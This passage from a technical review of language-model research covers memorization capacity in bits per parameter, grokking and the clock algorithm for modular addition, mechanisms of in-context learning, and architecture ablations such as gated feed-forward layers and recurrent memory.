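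In another test, with 9,216 triples, they made the vocabulary 48 times smaller, and the width the model needed rose from 6 to 45. By the same way of counting bits, the model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and 1.8 with the small one. So the exponential growth seems to come mostly from where the parameters were, and the study supports Allen-Zhu and Li's figure more than it challenges it.

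The paper by Basareh and colleagues is more convincing on the importance of training. In their main experiments, they searched over many training settings, including the learning-rate schedule and the penalty on large parameters. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the models needed far more parameters for the same data. They also tried structured triples, with relations like "sibling of", where each fact implies its reverse. With full tuning, the models exploited this structure and needed a smaller width than for random triples, but with limited tuning they needed the same width. Any measured capacity therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the model.

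Theorems about what a transformer could store in principle give much higher figures. Basareh and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly √*N* parameters are enough to memorize *N* labels. But *N* arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain *N* bits, so storing a million of them in about a thousand parameters would require each parameter to hold about 1,000 bits, while real parameters have 16 or 32.

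### Adapters and random labels

Developers often adapt a finished model by freezing it and training a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing matrix of the model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-string experiment on adapters. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Training all the parameters of the same model gave 3.95 bits per parameter, close to Morris and colleagues' figure for 32-bit parameters.

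The measured capacity depended on where the adapter was placed and how long it was trained, as well as on its number of parameters. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one in the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the one in the attention layers stored 2.03. Stopping training after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 lowered the measured capacity by 14–34%. Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a frozen network with random parameters. Once they let training adjust the scale of the network's output, these adapters stored at least as much as those on a pretrained model. Storing arbitrary information evidently doesn't depend on anything the frozen model has learned.

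*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter. Song and Ye trained small two-layer transformers to memorize random labels for four-token inputs, and counted only the bits in the labels. The network also has to tell the inputs apart, which this count leaves out. That omission cannot fully explain the low figure, because Basareh and colleagues also counted only the answers. Song and Ye used one fixed training protocol, so the difference in tuning may explain part of the gap.

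| Measurement | What counts as a stored bit | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Any shortening of random strings | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | About 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Third items of random triples, sets of 1,560 or more | 2.04–2.19 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | Any shortening of random strings | 2.0–3.4 per trained parameter |
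| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

### Fifteen trillion tokens do not fit

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token.

If the model's loss is 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, that is the average information left in each token after accounting for the model's predictions. Storing the text word for word would then take another 43 trillion bits, about 1,500 times the model's capacity.

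The figure of 3.6 comes from models of at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to one 400 times larger is an extrapolation. The conclusion holds without that figure, because a parameter stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits, and even at that rate the model would have less than 0.01 bits per token.

Yet models do reproduce some passages word for word. They can because 0.002 bits per token is an average, and a model need not spread its capacity evenly. At 2.9 bits per token, 28.8 billion bits are enough for about 10 billion tokens of exact text, or one in every 1,500, if the model stored nothing else. A passage of 100 tokens takes only 290 bits. If text behaves like Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, where more exposures led to more storage, a model is most likely to store passages that its training text repeats many times, such as famous speeches and software licences. Some passages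 also take hardly any space because they are predictable to anyone who knows the language or the subject.

### When real text exceeds the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with 64-token passages from a collection of web pages, using a larger model trained on much more text as a reference. As the training set grew, unintended memorization rose and then fell. The loss on new text started to improve only when the information in the training set exceeded the model's capacity, at about 100,000 passages. Double descent appeared at the same point.

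One explanation in the 2025 paper is that a model with no room left to store passages separately has to store what they have in common. The paper calls this change "grokking", a word that usually means a delayed improvement during a single training run. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses the word.

Limited capacity may push a model towards general patterns, but a model can learn them without that limit. Zhang and colleagues found that an image network able to memorize random labels did well on new images when trained on true labels. Song and Ye found that some small transformers learned a rule of arithmetic without first memorizing the examples, even though the models' estimated capacity was larger than the training set.

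Morris and colleagues also gave the models the first part of a passage and checked whether they continued it exactly. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on large datasets completed training passages about as often as unseen passages, so their successes came from generalization. Morris and colleagues had removed all duplicates from the text, so they didn't test passages that the web repeats thousands of times.

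A related test, membership inference, uses a model's loss on a passage to guess whether the passage was in its training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the success of such guesses from the ratio of capacity to data. They checked it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, far larger than those whose capacity they had measured. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three training sets of different sizes, and the scores for the largest model were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For models with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, such as Olmo 3, the formula predicts that membership inference on an average passage will do no better than chance.

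### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the number of parameters in their models. If facts take up space, a model that knows more obscure facts should be larger. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026), Li used this idea to estimate the sizes of closed models. He wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. He then fitted a line relating the scores of 89 open models to the logarithms of their known sizes, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion.

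The capacity measurements motivate this method but contribute little to its estimates. A founding year within the last five centuries takes about 9 bits to store, so 1,400 such answers take about 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters at 2 bits each. The estimate comes from the fitted line, and it depends on the assumption that closed models learned from similar text to open models and answer in a similar way.

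Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but Li's code replaced any negative score for a level with zero, which the paper said it did not do. This raised the scores of small models most, because they guess wrongly more often. Scores therefore rose more slowly with size, and a high score corresponded to an enormous model. The second problem was that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After correcting both, Sturb and LawrenceC got 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with an interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They don't trust this figure either, and present it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices.

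Li accepted the criticism. He listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring and the choice of open models, and wrote that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revised paper removes the penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 questions and uses 93 open models. It puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even that interval is probably too narrow, since only two of the open models have more than 1 trillion.

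Refusals also distort the estimates. The revised method gives 1.3 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later version refusing to answer more often, which the score counts as not knowing the answer.

A different finding held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made. Among open models of the same size, newer ones did not know significantly more rare facts than older ones, at least between 2023 and early 2026. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a given size. These results fit the idea that better training can teach a skill to a smaller model but does not reduce the number of bits needed to store an arbitrary fact.

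### What a count of bits leaves out

A capacity figure doesn't show which facts a model keeps. Li's results suggest that this depends on how often the training text states a fact, and that the fame of its subject is only a rough guide. For places and institutions with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of those about founding years. For obscure ones, they answered 30% and 26% correctly. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge by name while few of them give the year it opened. But Li did not have the models' training data, so he inferred the frequencies from indirect signs such as page views.

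The amount a model has memorized does not determine what it can do. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the adapter learned from the correct answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it learned only from rewards for the model's own attempts. At equal accuracy, the supervised adapter had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as the GRPO adapter. When Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit numbers in the training data, the supervised adapter stored 92% of their bits. The GRPO adapter stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by itself and so never got a reward for it.

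Capacity can rule out some explanations of an ability but often leaves several open. A table of all sums of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries and takes about 8.8 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 2.4 million parameters could hold it. Every large language model has ample room for this table, so we can't tell from a model's size whether it looks up the sum or calculates it by carrying digits.

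## Experiments with small models on artificial tasks: delayed generalization and learning from the prompt

Researchers can test whether a network looks up its answers or calculates them by training a small one on a task for which they know every possible question and its answer. They can hold some questions back and be certain that the network never saw them, which isn't possible with a model trained on the web. Small networks also need so little computing power that researchers can train hundreds of them, and they are simple enough that people can sometimes work out the entire computation. However, MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* points out that it isn't always clear whether theories developed this way hold for larger models.

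### Grokking

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI wanted to know how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers. Their models memorized the examples and failed on new sums. MIT Technology Review reports that the researchers then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and found that the models had learned to add.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied this delay in small two-layer transformers. Most of their tasks used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 96 + 2 is 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 follows 11. It trained on part of the table of answers and had to fill in the rest.

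In one run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They named this delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking".

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a task that combined rearrangements of five objects, when networks trained on 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data made them take 40–50% longer to generalize. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training and new examples rose more or less together. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes to training. The networks failed to generalize at all on some tasks,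 such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, where they only memorized the training examples even with 95% of the table.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs to add modulo 113, and found that it converts numbers into angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a clock to explain the idea.

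Each hour on a clock face takes up 30°. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, we turn the hand by 270° and then by another 150°. The total of 420° is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can do this with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 270° and 150°, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network never has to subtract 12, because sines and cosines repeat after a full turn.

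To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* a score equal to the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle of *c*. On the clock, the score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock. With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer's neighbours are only 3.2° away and score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network widens the gap by using five circles at once, on which the hand turns 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far for each number. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

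The sines and cosines of the inputs come from the embedding table. Attention and the feed-forward layer multiply them, and the final matrix computes the scores. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had only added noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with the formulas the account predicts, which left accuracy unchanged.

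### A gradual change behind a sudden jump

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them earlier in training. They measured the loss when they kept only those frequencies, which shows how well the rotation method works by itself. They also measured the loss on training examples when they removed the five, which shows how much the network still relies on memorized answers. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training examples.

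| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new sums | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network therefore builds the rotation method over thousands of epochs while its answers to new sums hardly improve. Its accuracy on these sums jumps when the memorized answers, which interfere with the method, fade.

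Weight decay is a plausible cause of the fading. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between circuits that memorize and circuits that generalize. The network learns the memorizing circuit faster, but the generalizing one can produce equally confident answers with smaller parameters, so weight decay eventually favours it. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause.

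Other experiments suggest a more general mechanism. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on the size of the parameters. Parameters of almost any sufficiently large size can fit the training data, but only a limited range of sizes does well on new data, and a network that starts outside this range may take a long time to reach it. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, so it requires neither a transformer nor a circuit like the one for rotation.

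### How large a model must be to grok

Some of the transformers that Song and Ye trained had enough capacity to memorize their training examples but learned the rule straight away. They argue that the outcome depends on whether memorizing or generalizing is faster.

They trained models of many sizes on half of the table for modular division and recorded how many epochs each took to generalize, and how many the same models took to memorize an equal amount of random labels. Small models learned the division rule in fewer epochs than they needed to memorize random labels, and their generalization was not delayed. As models grew, both times fell, but memorization time fell more steeply. Above a certain size, the models memorized first and generalized later.

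Memorization time depended on *f*, the share of the model's estimated capacity that the data would fill:

epochs to memorize ≈ 12.1 · e^(11.1*f*)

A dataset that fills half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 epochs to memorize, while one that fills a tenth takes about 37. Training may therefore find a general rule first simply because memorizing is slow in a nearly full model.

For ten primes between 97 and 139, the model size at which the two times were equal correlated closely with the size at which all ten repetitions of a run began to show a delay. The delay typically began at a size 32% below the predicted one. Part of this correlation is built in, because the time to generalize also marks the end of the delay that Song and Ye wanted to predict. Extrapolating their fitted curves gives stronger evidence. The curves stop crossing when the prime exceeds about 168, which implies that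 no model of any size would grok consistently on larger tables. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. However, the size of the error changes with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each set-up.

### The same task, different algorithms

Training can find solutions to modular addition other than rotation. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues found that some one-layer transformers use what they called the Pizza algorithm, to distinguish it from the Clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings changes the circuit, and that simple networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than transformers do.

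Conversely, one algorithm can look like two if researchers don't know what to look for. Researchers who analysed networks trained on modular multiplication found no small set of frequencies and concluded that multiplication needs a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent messiness to the wrong mathematical tool. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. When the paper's analysis ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the multiplication circuit turned out to be the familiar rotation.

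### Learning from the prompt: copying earlier patterns

In-context learning means doing a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Given "Turkey: Ankara, Australia: Canberra, Canada:", a good model continues with "Ottawa". Grokking takes many thousands of parameter updates, but in-context learning happens in a single pass over the prompt, so gradient descent on the model's parameters can't directly explain it.

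One proposed mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define by how it treats repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Harrow gate" and later reaches "Harrow" again. Two attention heads in different layers work together:

1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for "gate" now includes the fact that "Harrow" came before.
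2. At the second "Harrow", the later head looks for a token that followed "Harrow", finds "gate" and raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. A model needs at least two layers to implement it, because the later head uses the earlier head's output.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and the model became much better at using context. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token. When they altered the architecture to change when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed to match. In small models, removing the heads removed much of the ability. For large models, they acknowledge that their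 evidence was mainly correlational.

Literal copying can't produce "Ottawa" because the word isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads copy more loosely, by finding an earlier item similar to the current one and predicting something similar to what followed it.

Training data and context length also affect whether and how quickly the heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that they form more slowly when contexts are longer. It also cites 2022 experiments in which in-context learning depended on burstiness, the tendency of words to appear in clusters, as a character's name does in one chapter of a novel.

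### Inferring the task

In 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed that a model uses the prompt to work out which of the tasks in its training text it is looking at. If so, its predictions should follow Bayes' rule:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) · P(examples | task)

Suppose that 80% of the lists in the training text give a country's largest city and 20% give its capital, and that 5% of entries in either kind of list give the other city by mistake. After "Turkey: Ankara", the probability that the list is about capitals rises from 20% to 83%. A second entry, "Australia: Canberra", raises it to 99%, and "Ottawa" becomes a much better prediction for Canada than "Toronto". The examples only identify the task, because the model learned the capitals during training.

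Xie and colleagues tested this on artificial text from several random sources, each with its own rules for which token follows which. Small models trained on this text got better at continuing a prompt as it contained more examples from one source. They failed when all the training text came from a single source, which left nothing to infer, and when the prompt came from a source they had never seen.

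### Gradient descent inside the network

Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2022 that the layers of a transformer can carry out a learning procedure on the examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) and the task is to find a list of weights *w* such that *w*·*x* predicts *y*. If we start from *w* = 0 and take one gradient step on the squared error with learning rate η, we get *w* = η Σ *yᵢxᵢ*. The prediction for a new *x* is then

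η Σ *yᵢ* (*xᵢ* · *x*)

This is the formula for attention without the softmax, with the new *x* as the query, each *xᵢ* as a key and each *yᵢ* as a value. With η = 0.2 and the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), the step gives *w* = 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 3, so the prediction for 4 is 12. The weight *w* exists only in the network's internal values, and the network's parameters do not change.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one-layer networks without softmax on many such problems, and the networks ended up very close to this construction. In the same year, Akyürek and colleagues found that on similar problems the predictions of shallow ordinary transformers resembled those of gradient descent, while the predictions of deeper ones resembled the exact best fit.

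### Where the explanations conflict

The three explanations conflict less than they seem to. Bayesian inference describes which predictions a model makes, while induction heads and gradient descent describe how it might compute them. On linear problems whose true weights come from a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the standard method of ridge regression, and gradient descent gives almost the same answer after enough steps. So finding that a model's predictions match one method on these problems doesn't show which explanation is right.

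A model that only chooses among tasks it saw in training should fail on a new task, but a model that fits the examples in the prompt should succeed. In 2023 Raventós and colleagues tested this by varying the number of different linear problems in the training data. With few problems, transformers behaved as if only those problems existed. Above a threshold number of problems, they solved unseen ones about as well as ridge regression. The same architecture can therefore do either, depending on how varied its training data are.

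Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found that the length of training also matters. They could predict the outputs of small transformers throughout training as a weighted mixture of two strategies, one that considers only the tasks seen in training and one that allows for any task of the same general type. The weights depended on how well each strategy fit the data and how complex it was. With long training, models often moved from the general strategy to relying on memorized tasks, which is the opposite of grokking. Greater task variety delayed this shift.

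Evidence from language models is mixed. In 2022 Min and colleagues replaced the labels of the examples in prompts with random ones, and accuracy barely fell. This fits the idea that examples mainly identify the task, since learning from random labels would have made the models much less accurate. But in 2023 Wei and colleagues reported that large models can follow labels that are consistently reversed, such as "negative" for a favourable film review, so these models evidently learn something from the labels. The evidence that in-context learning works like gradient descent is weaker. In 2023 Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning in a 7-billion-parameter language model with gradient descent on the same examples, and the two responded differently to the order of the examples.

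### What holds in models trained on ordinary text

Induction heads have held up best under further testing. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that tested three language models on artificial sequences after disabling all their induction heads. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion became much worse. Disabling an equal number of other heads had little effect.

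These sequences suit induction heads, though, and the result may not extend to tasks like the one with capitals. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads in 12 language models with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. Accuracy on tasks with a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. This finding probably doesn't contradict Olsson and colleagues' measurements of how much context lowers the loss on ordinary text, where repeated names and phrases matter a lot. But it does count against their broader suggestion that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Gan and colleagues list in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to bring under a single theory, and these results suggest that it is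 more than one phenomenon.

The evidence for grokking in pretraining is much weaker. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined ten versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, saved during training. Li and colleagues counted a passage as memorized once its loss was low and stayed low, and found that scores on related test questions improved only later. The delay varied between groups of data, and they report that a simultaneous jump across the whole model "cannot be found". But a low loss doesn't prove memorization, because OLMoE saw most text about once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can be low before training reaches it.

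Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each version before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". For five points of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. However, the researchers dropped a sixth point because it showed no delay. Phrases that appear on the web also probably contain more common words, which could itself make them easier. The experiment shows that the models learned pairs with familiar phrases first, but not that they went through the long period of perfect memorization seen in arithmetic.

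In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found the circles for addition in three much larger language models, with 6 to 8 billion parameters, working on sums of two numbers below 100. The models represent a number by its position on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line that tracks its overall size. The circle with a period of 10 tracks the last digit. When they replaced a model's internal values for a number with values computed from this description, the effect on the answer was nearly the same as with the real values. This is good evidence that the models don't simply look up these sums in a memorized table.

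They couldn't find the central step of the Clock algorithm, which combines the circles of the two numbers into those of the sum. Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models, also depended the least on the circles. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the same models in 2024, concluded that the models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb instead of one algorithm. Both accounts could be partly right, since neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers might use the circles to detect those patterns.

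### Why a task with one clean algorithm can mislead

Modular addition has one short rule that is right for every pair of numbers, so a network that has learned it loses no accuracy when the memorized answers fade. Language requires both general patterns and memorized exceptions. A model can form "walked" by rule but has to store "went", and no rule gives the year in which a bridge opened. A cleanup phase that removed everything memorized would therefore make a language model worse.

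The long delay before generalization also depends on repeating a small dataset thousands of times. Power et al. and Nanda et al. both saw the delay shrink or vanish with more data. If pretraining shows no grokking across the whole model, that is roughly what we would expect from these experiments. It isn't evidence that language models fail to form general circuits, since those could develop gradually with no visible jump.

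Researchers recognized the rotation method because they already understood the mathematics of modular addition, but some still missed the same method in multiplication until someone reordered the numbers. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to detect sarcasm or summarize a contract, so we would not know which patterns to look for. A language model may also have several partial methods for one task, and its neurons are involved in many tasks at once, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network only did addition.

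Artificial experiments on in-context learning have a similar advantage, because the experimenter knows exactly which tasks the training data contain and how common each one is, and can calculate what Bayes' rule predicts. No such list exists for web text, so almost any answer from a large language model could count as inference over some unknown set of tasks. This makes the Bayesian explanation hard to refute for large language models.

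## Experiments that change one ingredient: architecture, data and further training

Developers test which parts of a large language model matter by changing one part at a time. In these experiments, called ablations, they train two models that differ in only one component, using the same data and the same amount of computation, and compare their losses or test scores. They rely on such comparisons because nobody can yet reverse-engineer a large model trained on ordinary text the way Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that does modular addition.

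If everything else is equal, an ablation shows that the component causes the improvement. But its result is a difference between two numbers, which many mechanisms could produce. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure without showing how.

### Gated feed-forward layers

An ordinary feed-forward layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. A gated layer computes two products at the start instead of one and multiplies them together, entry by entry:

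output = W₂(φ(W*x*) ⊙ V*x*)

Here *x* is the token's vector, W, V and W₂ are parameter matrices, φ is the nonlinear function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Each entry of the first product scales the matching entry of the second.

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several versions of the gated feed-forward layer in a model that learned to fill in missing segments of text. Gating adds a matrix to each feed-forward layer, so he narrowed the gated layers from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep parameters and computation equal to those of the ungated model.

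| Layer | Gated? | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| Swish | No | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| Bilinear (a gate without φ) | Yes | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU (a gate with Swish) | Yes | 1.944 | 1.636 |

Repeated short runs of the same design varied by 0.01 or less, so the differences between gated and ungated layers are not noise. Swish and SwiGLU use the same nonlinear function, so the improvement comes from the multiplication. Even the bilinear layer, whose only nonlinearity is the multiplication, beat every ungated layer. But the experiment doesn't show why multiplication helps, and Shazeer offered no explanation, attributing the success of gated layers to "divine benevolence". Developers adopted SwiGLU anyway, in models including LLaMA and Qwen.

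Two explanations appeared in 2026. In one, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues argue that gates make training faster. They analyze the neural tangent kernel, whose weakest component takes longest to learn. The number of training steps needed grows with the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest component strength to its smallest. For two-layer networks trained on *n* random examples of *d* numbers each, this ratio grows as *n*/*d* without a gate but only as *n*/*d*² with one. The gate roughly multiplies the kernel's value for two examples *x* and *x*′ by *x*·*x*′/*d*, which is near zero when the examples are unrelated, so learning one disturbs the other less. In their experiments, which included GPT-2, gated and ungated models with the same training loss had about the same generalization gap.

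Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, argues instead that gates let a network represent curves with fewer neurons. The output of a ReLU neuron is a straight line with one kink. An active gated neuron multiplies two straight lines, which gives a parabola. When a network with *P* parameters approximates a smooth function of one variable, its error should therefore fall as 1/*P*³ with gates and 1/*P*² without them. The measured exponents were 3.12 with gates and 2.18 without. The advantage was smaller on harder problems and disappeared on a dataset of California house prices, where both exponents were 0.09. Queiruga acknowledges that the effect may not dominate in large models.

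If Queiruga's explanation were the main one for language models, the advantage of gates should grow with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared modern transformers with versions without gates or three other changes made since 2017. As computation increased, the loss of both kinds fell at nearly the same rate. This is evidence against Queiruga's explanation, although the largest model had only 29 million parameters. In Shazeer's results, the gap between ReLU and SwiGLU also narrowed from 0.053 to 0.041 with eight times as much training, as we might expect if gates mainly speed up learning.

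However, Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers only two-layer networks in lazy training, so the success of gates in language models still has no established explanation. Researchers continue to study gates by ablation. For example, *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tests whether the gate must be able to grow without limit.

### Attention against a fixed-size memory

A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so each new token takes more work as the text gets longer. Recurrent models, which include state-space models such as Mamba2, avoid this by compressing everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. One of the simplest kinds, gated linear attention, keeps a matrix *S* and updates it at every token:

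*S*(new) = *S*(old) · Diag(α) + *vk*ᵀ

The numbers in α make old content fade. The new token's key and value are *k* and *v*. The model reads from the memory by multiplying *S* by a query *q*. Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate design, computes what the memory already returns for *k* and then writes only a correction.

A recurrent model with a fixed-size memory of *b* bits can store at most 2^*b* states. If there are more possible texts than that, at least two must leave the memory in the same state, and the model can't reproduce both. No such model can therefore copy arbitrarily long texts exactly. Experimenters have also found that recurrent models are weak at copying and at looking up numbers in a phone book. *Physics of Language Models* cites a phone-book test in which a Mamba2 model with 8 billion parameters showed this weakness.

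The same paper, by Allen-Zhu, describes a simpler test on transformers and three kinds of recurrent model, all trained on a trillion tokens of the same data. The models read five statements of people's birth years, scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text, and had to give one person's year. Choosing at random among the five years would score 20%. These are the results for models with 8 billion parameters:

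| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% for the better of two | At most 50.2% |

The recurrent models had more than enough memory to store five birth years. Each held about a million numbers per layer, or 33 million in total. Even at one bit per number, that would be enough to store about two million random tokens, so the counting argument can't explain a failure at 2,000 tokens.

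Interference is a more plausible cause. If we ignore fading, the memory of gated linear attention returns the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by *k*·*q*, so every background token whose key slightly resembles the query adds some noise. A transformer's attention exponentiates these products, so weak matches count for much less. Allen-Zhu thinks that recurrent models are slow to learn to retrieve information, and he doesn't rule out that better data or much longer training would fix the problem.

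The usual benchmarks don't reveal this weakness. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer averaged 66.9 on 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, and the recurrent models averaged 67.3 to 68.0. The recurrent models also scored nearly perfectly at 500 tokens on a popular retrieval test, in which models look for a "magic number" hidden in a long text. The sentence containing the number is easier to find than a birth year because it stands out from the text around it.

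Hybrid models combine both kinds of layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next alternates them, and Falcon-H1 runs them side by side. Allen-Zhu cites evidence that adding attention to Mamba2 improves phone-book lookup at 8 billion parameters. His own small-scale hybrids also got better at retrieval.

They did not become reliable at two-step questions, such as finding the birth year of someone described only as born in the same year as another person. Ordinary transformers also did poorly on these. With three years to choose from, the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% accuracy when there was no background text, and smaller ones stayed near chance. Allen-Zhu suggests that in hybrids the attention layers retrieve information from the prompt while the recurrent layers are good at stored knowledge, but he has not tested this directly.

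### Canon layers

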